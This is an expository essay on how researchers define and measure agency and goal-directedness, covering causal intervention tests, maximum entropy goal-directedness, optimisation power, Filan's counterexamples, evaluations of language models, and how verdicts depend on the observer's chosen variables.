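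If the test includes the process that created a system, almost anything that somebody made counts as an agent. A spoon would have a different shape if soup behaved differently, but only because its designer would have adapted to the difference. A *Discovering Agents* coauthor has since suggested reserving the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves, rather than inheriting their agency from whatever produced them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A spinal reflex only inherits its agency, because it would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world. The suggestion is still informal, but it puts the spoon and its designer in different categories, which seems right.

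Freezing a program doesn't always stop it from adapting. Abel and colleagues point out that an observer can count any change in a policy's output as adaptation, or can call the policy fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. If the frozen program can remember its earlier runs, it might start heading left after many runs without cheese, even though none of its learned settings had changed. In practice, language models can learn some things from the prompt, the text they receive from the user, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective*. An experimenter would therefore have to test a frozen model before concluding that it can't adapt.

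### How long does it have to adapt?

MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by making changes on different timescales and seeing which ones it can keep up with.

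Whether a system passes can depend on how long it has to adapt. The mouse fails if the experimenter watches only the first run after moving the cheese, but passes once it has had time to learn. A reflex may fail within one lifetime but pass over thousands of generations. In that case the lineage has adapted rather than any animal in it, so allowing more time can also change which system is being tested.

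Changing over a long time isn't enough to produce a terminal arrow. A boulder wears down over a million years, but it would wear down in the same way if its shape had no effect on anything else.

A yes or no answer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the timescale and what the system includes. MacDermott and colleagues also propose measuring how well a system adapts, for example by its *regret*, the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. After the cheese moves, the frozen program has a regret of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while a mouse that has learned to head left has none. Researchers could also measure how many changes of environment and of goal a system can handle.

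A system also seems to need a causal model to generalise robustly when conditions shift. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, attributes this result to Richens and Everitt (2024).

### What if nobody can tell it about the change?

The experiments work only if the system can find out what has changed. People are easy to test because someone can tell them, while a mouse has to learn from repeated runs. A system that doesn't change its policy may have no goal, or it may not have found out about the change.

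Psychologists face this problem when they try to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes their two standard tests. In *contingency degradation*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers the food whether or not it presses. An animal that was pressing to get food presses less. In *outcome devaluation*, an animal learns two actions that bring different rewards, such as pressing a lever for food pellets and pulling a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it have as much of one reward as it wants, then checks whether it does the corresponding action less. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, degradation changes what the action does and devaluation changes the utility.

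During the final devaluation test, experimenters withhold the reward so that the animal can't learn anything new from it, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains. This makes devaluation a stricter test than repeated runs. A mouse that learned only by trial and error could adapt to moved cheese, given enough runs, but would fail the devaluation test. To pass, it would have to work out from what it already knew that the action was no longer worthwhile.

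The same animal may pass at one time and fail at another. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that animal studies have found that goal-directed actions can become habits after long training, but that researchers have struggled to reproduce this in people. Many animal studies also found no such change. When the change does occur, the result applies to a particular action at a particular stage of training, not to the animal as a whole.

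A poorly communicated change can also produce the wrong verdict. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that goal-directed actions look like habits if the experimenter doesn't devalue the reward properly. A person who still wants the reward has good reason to keep working for it.

An experimenter can sometimes check separately whether a system has registered the change, for instance by offering an animal the devalued food and seeing whether it still eats it. This requires a second behaviour to observe. If a system has only one output and doesn't change it, the experimenter can't tell an agent that hasn't registered the change from a device. Resuming training may be the only way to give the frozen program the information, but then the system under test includes the training process.

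A completely paralysed person has a different problem, because they can be told about the change but can't act in response. MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that they don't call such a person an agent, so an AI that relied on this test alone to find people would overlook anyone who is completely paralysed.

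## How strongly does the system steer towards a goal?

One mouse gets its cheese four times in five, and another always gets it. If both would adapt to the cheese being moved, Kenton and colleagues' test counts both as agents and can't rank them. Graded measures can rank them, some by how well a goal predicts a system's choices and others by how unlikely its results would be without any steering.

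### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. Unlike the mouse on the icy floor, the mouse in their example can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the utility function is +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't.

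To make predictions from this goal, the observer has to decide how competent the mouse is. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, because an agent can pursue a goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve, and for each one they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Such a policy assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

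P(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

where s is what the mouse sees, U(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β describes how reliably the mouse picks the better option. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. If β is negative, it favours the worse option.

The observer picks the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does and compares the result with guessing. If there are n options,

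MEG = max over β of E[log P(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where E is the average over the mouse's actual choices. When a system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for all of them.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is then log 2. With this value, exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is 0.5, so the formula gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so with probability 0.6 scores 0.02.

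The adjustable β solves a problem with an older method, which put the utility function straight into the formula with β fixed at 1. Under that method, the average log probability for a mouse that never misses is −0.13, but doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 raises it to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way. With MEG, halving β cancels out the doubling, so the score stays the same.

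MEG is zero for a system that chooses at random. The maximum score is the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each one, and a system reaches it if its policy is the only optimal one. This maximum rises with the size of the problem. Over ten separate choices like the mouse's, it is 6.93 nats, and a mouse that is right 80% of the time scores 1.93. That is more than a perfect mouse can score on a single choice, so it makes little sense to compare scores from problems of different sizes.

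A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's position, and just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that some people would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed. They suggest putting a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but leave it out for simplicity.

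As a result, the frozen program that always heads right on the icy floor gets the same score whether its policy is the best or the worst possible. When the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, heading right is the only optimal policy, and the program scores 0.69. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times in ten, heading right is the worst possible policy, but the program still scores 0.69. With the minus sign, its score would fall to −0.69.

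For the frozen program, the Bayesian comparison of Orseau and colleagues could not distinguish between "seeks cheese" and "always goes right". MEG, by contrast, gives the program the maximum score, because it compares the goal's predictions with pure chance rather than with those of a mechanical rule. A high MEG score therefore means that the goal predicts the behaviour well, but a simple mechanical rule might predict it equally well.

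MEG also can't distinguish two systems that behave identically in the circumstances the observer has chosen. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two noughts-and-crosses players, one that searches ahead for the best move and one that looks up each move in a table. Under the normal rules their policies are the same, so they get the same MEG score. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly but the second plays terribly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG again after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but they leave this for later work.

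A small difference in behaviour can change the score by an arbitrarily large amount. For example, two policies might differ only at the first step, where one goes left and the other goes right, but then spend their time in different places.

### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal can calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. This risks the problem McGregor and colleagues identified, that every system fits some goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by restricting what the utility function may depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every policy that never chooses at random gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Most policies score lower when the utility function can depend only on the state of the world, though the score then varies with the variables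 the observer picks.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a result about intermediate goals. The mouse on the icy floor sees nothing before it moves, and its choice affects whether it gets the cheese only through the square where it lands. In cases like this, the mouse scores at least as high for reaching particular squares as it does for getting the cheese. An observer can therefore see evidence of a distant goal without waiting for it. If a system is steering towards some state next week, and its actions affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must also be steering towards something tomorrow. But the result also means that MEG can't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or the square, which the checks for terminal arrows could.

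MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. Most of the top row is a cliff, and three times in ten the wind blows the agent one extra square up. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each step on the cliff, and it gains 10 for reaching the goal.

One experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored the optimal policy each time. For the version with an unknown goal, a small neural network was trained to find the utility function that best predicted the policy. The scores are in nats.

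| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal drops by about half, although not steadily. All four policies are optimal, but when the goal is large, many other policies do well too, so success is weaker evidence that the system is steering. The score for the best goal found hardly changes, because an agent with four goal squares still heads for the nearest ones. A goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better than the goal it was given. An AI that used this method to work out what people want would tend to conclude that someone who would be happy with any café, but always goes to the nearest one, wants that café in particular.

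The first row shows that the search is imperfect. The best score over a class of goals can't be lower than the score for one member of the class, yet 34.3 is lower than 37.8. The network could presumably have represented the true goal, but the search found a worse one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, the agent took a random step with probability ε and the best step otherwise.

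| ε | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But the score for the true goal is already down to 2.4 when only one step in ten is random, compared with 37.8 for the perfect policy. MacDermott and colleagues don't explain this drop. It may come from how the formula treats mistakes. The best β gives the predicted policy the same average reward as the real one. An agent that makes random mistakes sometimes walks off the cliff, which lowers its average. Under the formula, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, so the predicted policy can match that low average only by making many small mistakes, which makes the predictions vague. If this is right, the measure could badly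 underrate people, who sometimes make serious mistakes while plainly pursuing a goal.

To use the method, an observer needs to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be too slow for anything much bigger than a small grid.

### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures like MEG fail when a goal is out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is an optimal policy. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

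MacDermott and colleagues had already proved the opposite, that MEG is zero for any utility function the system can't affect. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, every policy achieves the same average utility. The most random policy with that average is to toss a coin, so the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as chance does. MEG measures the difference between the two, which is zero.

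Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the empty maze, so every behaviour there is equally goal-directed. But that shared score is still zero, whereas a perfect mouse scores 0.69 for a single choice when there is cheese.

The paper's next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. As worded, the theorem covers only cases with no causal path from the choice to the utility. The mouse's choice does lead to the outcome, so the paper says the theorem may or may not apply here, depending on how one draws the causal graph. But the proof requires only that all policies achieve the same average utility, and they do, so MEG is zero however one draws the graph. MEG could be positive if the mouse cared how soon it fell in and could delay the fall, because it could then steer towards a later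 fall.

The empty maze does show that MEG fails to separate having a goal from being able to achieve it, which is a different weakness from the one Rajcic and Søgaard describe. A hungry mouse that methodically searches every corner of a maze without cheese seems to be looking for cheese, but MEG gives it a score of zero. MEG could also miss a prisoner's wish to go home, just as the causal test misses a paralysed person.

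A further objection is that the standard calculation doesn't work for systems that respond to one another, because their causal graph contains a loop. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice in the same maze, each deciding where to go while watching the other. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could keep the calculation simple by treating one mouse as a fixed part of the other's surroundings, but that would ignore any bluffing between them. Systems that respond to one another are a serious practical problem because people constantly adapt to each other.

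Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they start from Dennett's intentional stance and describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

### Measuring results instead of choices

An older approach disregards how a system chooses and looks at what it achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst. The observer counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one and divides by the total. *Optimisation power* is the negative logarithm of this fraction:

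OP = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

If only 8 of 1,024 possible outcomes are at least as good as the one a system achieves, the fraction is 1/128 and the system's optimisation power is 7 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction.

Counting outcomes assumes they would all be equally likely without the system, which is rarely true. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system did nothing or took some standard action. If the eight best outcomes have a combined default probability of one half, achieving the eighth best shows only 1 bit of optimisation power, rather than the 7 bits given by counting.

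For an action with uncertain results, the observer averages the score over the possible outcomes. Suppose the default for the mouse on the icy floor is to pick a direction by tossing a coin, which gets it the cheese half the time. Getting the cheese then scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0. Heading right succeeds with probability 0.70, so it scores 0.70 bits, and heading left scores 0.30. Unlike MEG, this measure distinguishes the best policy from the worst. But a mouse that just tosses the coin scores 0.50 bits, although it isn't steering at all.

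Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers weighting outcomes by their utility, but finds that anyone could then make the score as low as they liked by adding a terrible outcome to the list, even one that never happens. The same researchers later listed six conditions that a measure based on utilities might reasonably meet, such as being zero when expected utility doesn't change. They proved that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility on some chosen scale.

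A high score isn't enough to show that a system has a goal, because an observer can always choose the ranking of outcomes after seeing the result. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have shown 30 bits of optimisation power, but writing the sequence down also takes 30 bits, so positing the goal doesn't shorten the description. Yudkowsky's rule is that talk of goals is justified only if it shortens the whole description and no simpler description does the job. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "always lands heads" describes it without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues later made a similar comparison, but with explicit mixtures of devices and agents.

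Readers commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raise two further problems. First, pressing a button that brings about the best possible world would show far more optimisation power than pressing one that delivers a taco, even though both buttons are equally easy to press. Second, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score may depend mostly on where they are. The default distribution is supposed to account for this, but one reader objects that working out the right default is most of the problem.

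The default also makes it difficult to use the measure to find agents. To work out what would have happened without a system, an observer has to remove that system and leave everything else in place, which requires already knowing where the system is. Optimisation power can help to confirm that something is an agent, but another method is needed to find the candidates.

*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) measures effort, which Yudkowsky's formula leaves out. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the effort a random search would need to solve a problem divided by the effort the organism needs. Chis-Ciure and Levin applied this to amoebae following chemical trails and to flatworms regrowing their heads after exposure to barium. On conservative assumptions, the organisms were between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times more efficient than random search, so they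 scored from about 2.3 to 21. The top of that range shows how inefficient random search is when there are very many possibilities.

### How hard would it be to do as well?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, applied the idea of optimisation power to policies. A policy can always be described by spelling out its behaviour mechanically instead of naming a goal, so Kosoy compares the lengths of the two descriptions. A policy is strongly goal-directed if its goal has a short description but any policy that serves the goal equally well requires a long one.

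The cost could simply be the length of the shortest program that carries out the policy. Kosoy first thought this wouldn't work, because "try every possible policy and use the best one for this goal" is a very short program, so every optimal policy would count as cheap once its goal and beliefs were specified. Kosoy's original measure therefore also charges for time and memory, both when a program works out the policy and when it runs it. Kosoy later realised that length alone can work, because the beliefs may be ones that no program can compute exactly, and then no program can carry out the search. Call the total cost in the original measure C. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs about the world such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

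C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

where D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point that favours simple worlds.

Suppose describing the goal takes 20 bits, describing the beliefs takes another 30, and describing the simplest policy that does equally well takes 500. Then g is 450. Chess is similar, since the rules fit on a page but playing well takes either a great deal of calculation or an enormous table. Now suppose someone invents a goal that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is around zero or lower. The same applies to the contrived goals that McGregor and colleagues built for every deterministic policy. With a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially optimisation power measured over policies instead of outcomes, with a default distribution that favours simple policies.

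The value of g is hard to calculate for a real system because it depends on the simplest of all the policies that do equally well. Kosoy left open how much computation this would take.

An agent's mistaken beliefs can also make its goal hard to identify. In a reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a reader imagines Alice, who loves paintings and has spent her life in a room with one button. She presses it often because everyone has told her, with convincing proof, that it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. An observer who judges her policy by its real effects will decide that she wants to destroy paintings. Judging it by her own beliefs gives the right answer, but the observer then has to find those beliefs somewhere in her head. MEG has the same difficulty when the observer calculates expected utility from the button's real effects,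 because Alice's policy is then the worst possible for someone who wants more paintings.

### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Many of these measures compare what happens with what would happen if the system were absent or did something random. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues that this comparison can't define an optimiser. His example is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would spill or evaporate, so the cap makes the bottle far more likely to stay full. But the cap is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimising.

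Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's rule handles the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any goal. So Filan adds the example of a liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. Without a working liver, its owner would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would leave its owner with more money in the bank. By this standard the liver is an excellent optimiser of the bank balance, which is absurd.

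Filan concludes that a definition should refer to a system's inner workings. For example, *gradient descent*, the usual procedure for training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors, and anyone can see this by reading the code without running it. Being able to check a system before running it matters for safety, because training might produce a network that does its own optimising for a goal that has only happened to match the intended one so far.

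The comparison can also fail in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a form of argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone acts freely but a hidden mechanism would have forced the same act otherwise. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is behind the chair and will take over if Filan starts to play badly or disappears. If Filan has a 70% chance of winning and Shin has a 99% chance, removing Filan would make victory more likely, so the comparison implies that Filan is not optimising to win and might even be optimising to lose.

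MEG does no better with this case. If bad moves bring in Shin, they are the best way to win and good moves are the worst. Filan still gets a high score, but only because MEG doesn't distinguish best from worst, and with the minus sign Filan would appear to be trying to lose.

One reply to Filan accepts part of this result. If Filan cared only that this side of the board won, then not letting Shin play would be a mistake. But perhaps Filan's real goal is to win without help, and the good moves are optimal for that goal. This reply works if Filan has that goal, but it doesn't help with a player who wants to win by any means and hasn't noticed Shin.

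Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as a system, together with its surroundings, that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it along the way. This definition doesn't require a comparison with what would happen if the system were absent. The system's strength depends on how small the target set is and how much disturbance the system can withstand. Gradient descent qualifies because someone can alter the network's weights halfway through training and the procedure will start reducing errors again from there. However, changing other parts of the program while it is running would probably break it.

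The bottle cap fails this test. A capped bottle that starts full stays full, but one that starts half empty doesn't fill up, so there is no broad basin of starting states that lead to the target. Flint deals with the liver example by not asking which part of a system does the optimising. A living person, together with a workplace and a bank, may be an optimising system that tends towards a healthy bank balance, but the liver has no special role under the definition.

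Filan is right that Flint's definition also gives the right answer about the Go game, at least against a weaker opponent. The players, the board and Shin together tend towards a win for Filan's side. But they would do so even if Filan were asleep, so the definition correctly identifies steering at the table but not who is doing it, which makes it less useful for finding agents. Optimising systems are also a much wider class than agents. They include a tree that grows towards its full size despite poor soil and lost branches, and a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it. An AI looking for people would have to search within such systems for something more specific.

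### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to apply graded measures to large language models. MEG is awkward to use here because a model's most obvious effect on the world is the text it writes, and counting that text as the goal would make almost any model look fully goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2025) instead defines goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities to pursue a goal it has been given.

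The researchers first test, in controlled settings, each skill that a task needs. From the results they calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills as well as possible. Then they give it the whole task and compare its actual performance with the calculated one. Suppose a model's skills would allow it to succeed 90% of the time, but it succeeds only 60% of the time. Poor skills don't explain the gap, so the researchers attribute it to a lack of goal-directedness. A weaker model whose skills allow only 60% success would count as fully goal-directed if it achieved 60%.

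Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The definition fits the everyday idea of trying better than a plain success rate does. Rajcic and Søgaard think it could in theory also handle their mouse and stone examples, because it compares a system's performance only with the best its abilities allow. Under this definition, a stone's inability to move doesn't count as a failure to try.

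The method assumes that a model with all the separate skills can also combine them. But keeping a long plan in order while carrying out each step may be a skill in itself, and a model that lacks it would look unwilling when it was unable.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about measuring behaviour alone, that an agent may consistently fail because it lacks ability rather than goals. The researchers first checked the basic skills of an agent built on a language model, then changed its surroundings in controlled ways. The agent did about as well when a change left the task equally hard, and worse on harder tasks. It could handle tasks in which it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. Features that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task also affected its behaviour, which a test using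 only environments without such features would have missed.

The researchers also used *probes*, small programs trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to test whether information relevant to the goal was present before and after the model reasoned about what to do. This could help distinguish a model that has lost information about its goal from one that still has it but can't reach the goal. But a network can hold information that it doesn't use, so finding the goal there doesn't prove that it guides the model's actions.

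Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera had earlier tried to detect goal-directedness directly from a network's internal activity. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, they trained some networks with frequent feedback and others with sparse feedback, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. They assumed that sparse feedback, rather than frequent feedback, produces goal-directed networks. If that assumption is wrong, the classifier could distinguish the two groups perfectly without detecting goal-directedness.

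## How much do the verdicts depend on which variables are chosen?

Anyone running a causal experiment or calculating MEG must first list the variables that describe the system. Two careful observers may write different lists and, as a result, disagree, sometimes only about details and sometimes about whether there is an agent at all.

### Leaving a variable out

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention or people measured temperature on another scale. The algorithms therefore label the blueprint as a decision and the correctness of the reading as its utility.

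An observer who doesn't care about blueprints might leave out the blueprint variable. People would still have made a different thermometer for a different scale, so the thermometer now gets the label "decision". If the observer leaves out the readings instead, the designer seems to be choosing a blueprint in order to get a certain kind of thermometer, so the thermometer gets the label "utility".

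| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Any one of them alone | None | None |

In general, if a utility is left out of the graph, the variables that directly affect it are labelled as utilities instead, and if a decision is left out, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions. Kenton and colleagues think each labelling is reasonable in its context. The last row of the table follows from their definition, because a graph with a single variable has no arrows between mechanisms and so can't contain an agent.

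The mouse on the icy floor is a more serious case. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the graph, the label "utility" moves to the square where the mouse lands, and the mouse seems to want the right-hand square for its own sake. An AI could make the same mistake about people. If its world model included pharmacies but not illness, it might conclude that some people value going to pharmacies for its own sake.

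### One agent or two?

*Actor-critic* systems are a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the other part, the actor, uses these predictions to pick an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. In the model that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is

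W = −(R − Y)²

where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the actions are pressing a left or a right lever, and the critic predicts a reward of 3 for the left and 5 for the right. The actor presses the right lever. If the reward turns out to be 4, the critic's utility is −1. If an experimenter then swaps what the levers do, the critic learns new predictions and the actor switches levers. But if the experimenter prevents the critic from changing its predictions, the actor keeps pressing the right lever, whatever that lever now does. The algorithms find two agents with different goals because the critic adapts to what the levers do and the actor adapts only to the critic.

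A coarser graph contains only the action, the state and the reward. In this graph the action adapts directly to what the levers do, and the algorithms find one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate.

The coarse graph implies that the system is trying to influence the reward, and the state as a means to that. In the fine graph, neither the actor nor the critic has this goal, even though together they pursue reward. A higher reward helps the critic only if it makes the prediction more accurate, and the actor does just as well if a high prediction is false.

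This matters for safety because some researchers use such graphs to work out what a system has an incentive to control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had questioned this kind of analysis because in one apparently reasonable graph, the critic is the only agent. Applied to that graph, the analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. The correct fine graph avoids this error, but it has two agents, which the analysis can't handle, so it gives no answer. For now, the coarse graph is more useful for predicting what the system will try to do to the world, but only the fine graph shows that freezing the critic would stop the system from adapting.

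### Which variables are mechanisms?

Observers can disagree even when they list the same variables. MacDermott and colleagues show this with the mouse that sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. One observer draws the cheese's position, the mouse's direction and whether the mouse gets the cheese as ordinary variables. Another labels the cheese's position as a mechanism because it determines which direction succeeds.

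If moving the cheese is labelled as a change to a mechanism, the mouse responds by changing its policy, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find an agent. Without that label, the mouse's policy stays the same and produces a different output because its input is different, so the algorithms find no agent. MEG doesn't use these labels, so the mouse gets the same score in either case.

The unlabelled graph isn't good evidence against the mouse being an agent, because it leaves out what the causal test checks, which is whether the mouse would adapt if its actions had different effects. The observer could add a variable for something that normally stays the same from run to run, such as whether a conveyor belt carries the mouse to the opposite side. If the mouse learned to set off away from the cheese when the belt was running, the test would classify it as an agent.

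### What may the goal refer to?

MEG's verdicts depend on which variables the utility function may refer to. If these include the system's own actions, every policy that never chooses at random gets the maximum score, as the previous section explained. The rock in the pipe, whose possible actions are "stay" and "shift", always stays, so it scores 0.69 nats for the goal of staying, the same as a mouse that always finds its cheese.

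Leaving out the real goal can have the opposite effect. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse always goes to the cheese. If the observer records only which square the mouse reaches, the score is zero, because no preference for a square predicts which way the mouse will go. The level of detail also affects the score. If the cheese can be in any of four directions, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the observer records only whether it went towards the cheese, the same behaviour scores 0.69 nats.

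MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative to excluding the system's actions. The penalty would barely change the rock's score, because "stay" is about as simple as a goal can be. They also warn that a low score shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

### Is everything about agency relative?

Abel and colleagues argue that a better test could not remove this kind of dependence. They start from an account by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to serve them. According to Abel and colleagues, whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice the observer makes.

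An observer of a learning program built on a neural network could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The optimal policy can depend on this choice.

An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall doesn't seem to be the source of its fall when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues point out that the causal method for telling these cases apart depends on the choice of variables.

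Goals are easy to invent. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has that temperature as its goal, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

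Some of these examples support stronger conclusions than others. The learning program may have no single correct boundary, but there is good reason to reject the rock's supposed goal, because assuming the rock has a goal predicts nothing that "it is a rock" doesn't. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose between frames, but they leave that choice open. They also leave open a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim.

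### This piece of cheese, or any cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard object that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not accept cream cheese. They also ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the goal. An observer can always add another condition to a goal, such as the margin by which a tennis player wants to win. This is part of their case against objective measures of goal-directedness, although they accept that such measures may be useful.

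Experiments can answer many of these questions. An experimenter can replace the cheese with a different piece, offer cream cheese, or feed the mouse nuts first. If the mouse ignores the cheese after eating the nuts, it was probably just hungry. But no finite set of experiments can rule out every extra condition.

Often the difference between two goals doesn't matter. If they lead to the same behaviour in every maze the mouse will ever enter, they are equally good for predicting the mouse. The difference matters more to an AI that acts on someone's behalf, because the AI may create situations in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour. For example, a man who orders the same sandwich every day may love it or may just not want to think about lunch. An AI would need to know which before buying him a year's supply.

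### Relative but not arbitrary

Agency can be relative to a frame without the choices that make up the frame being arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call them arbitrary. A passenger walking forward on a train might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Once someone has chosen the frame, the speed is fixed. In the same way, once an observer has chosen the variables and labelled the mechanisms, the results of Kenton and colleagues' experiments are fixed.

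The comparison with speed is limited in two ways. First, anyone can convert one speed into the other by adding the speed of the train. The thermometer graphs have something like a conversion rule, because the labels move to neighbouring variables in a predictable way. But researchers have no general rule for agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave to future work how to remove variables from a graph that contains decisions and utilities. Second, observers on the train and on the ground agree that there is a passenger, whereas observers with different graphs may disagree about whether there is an agent.

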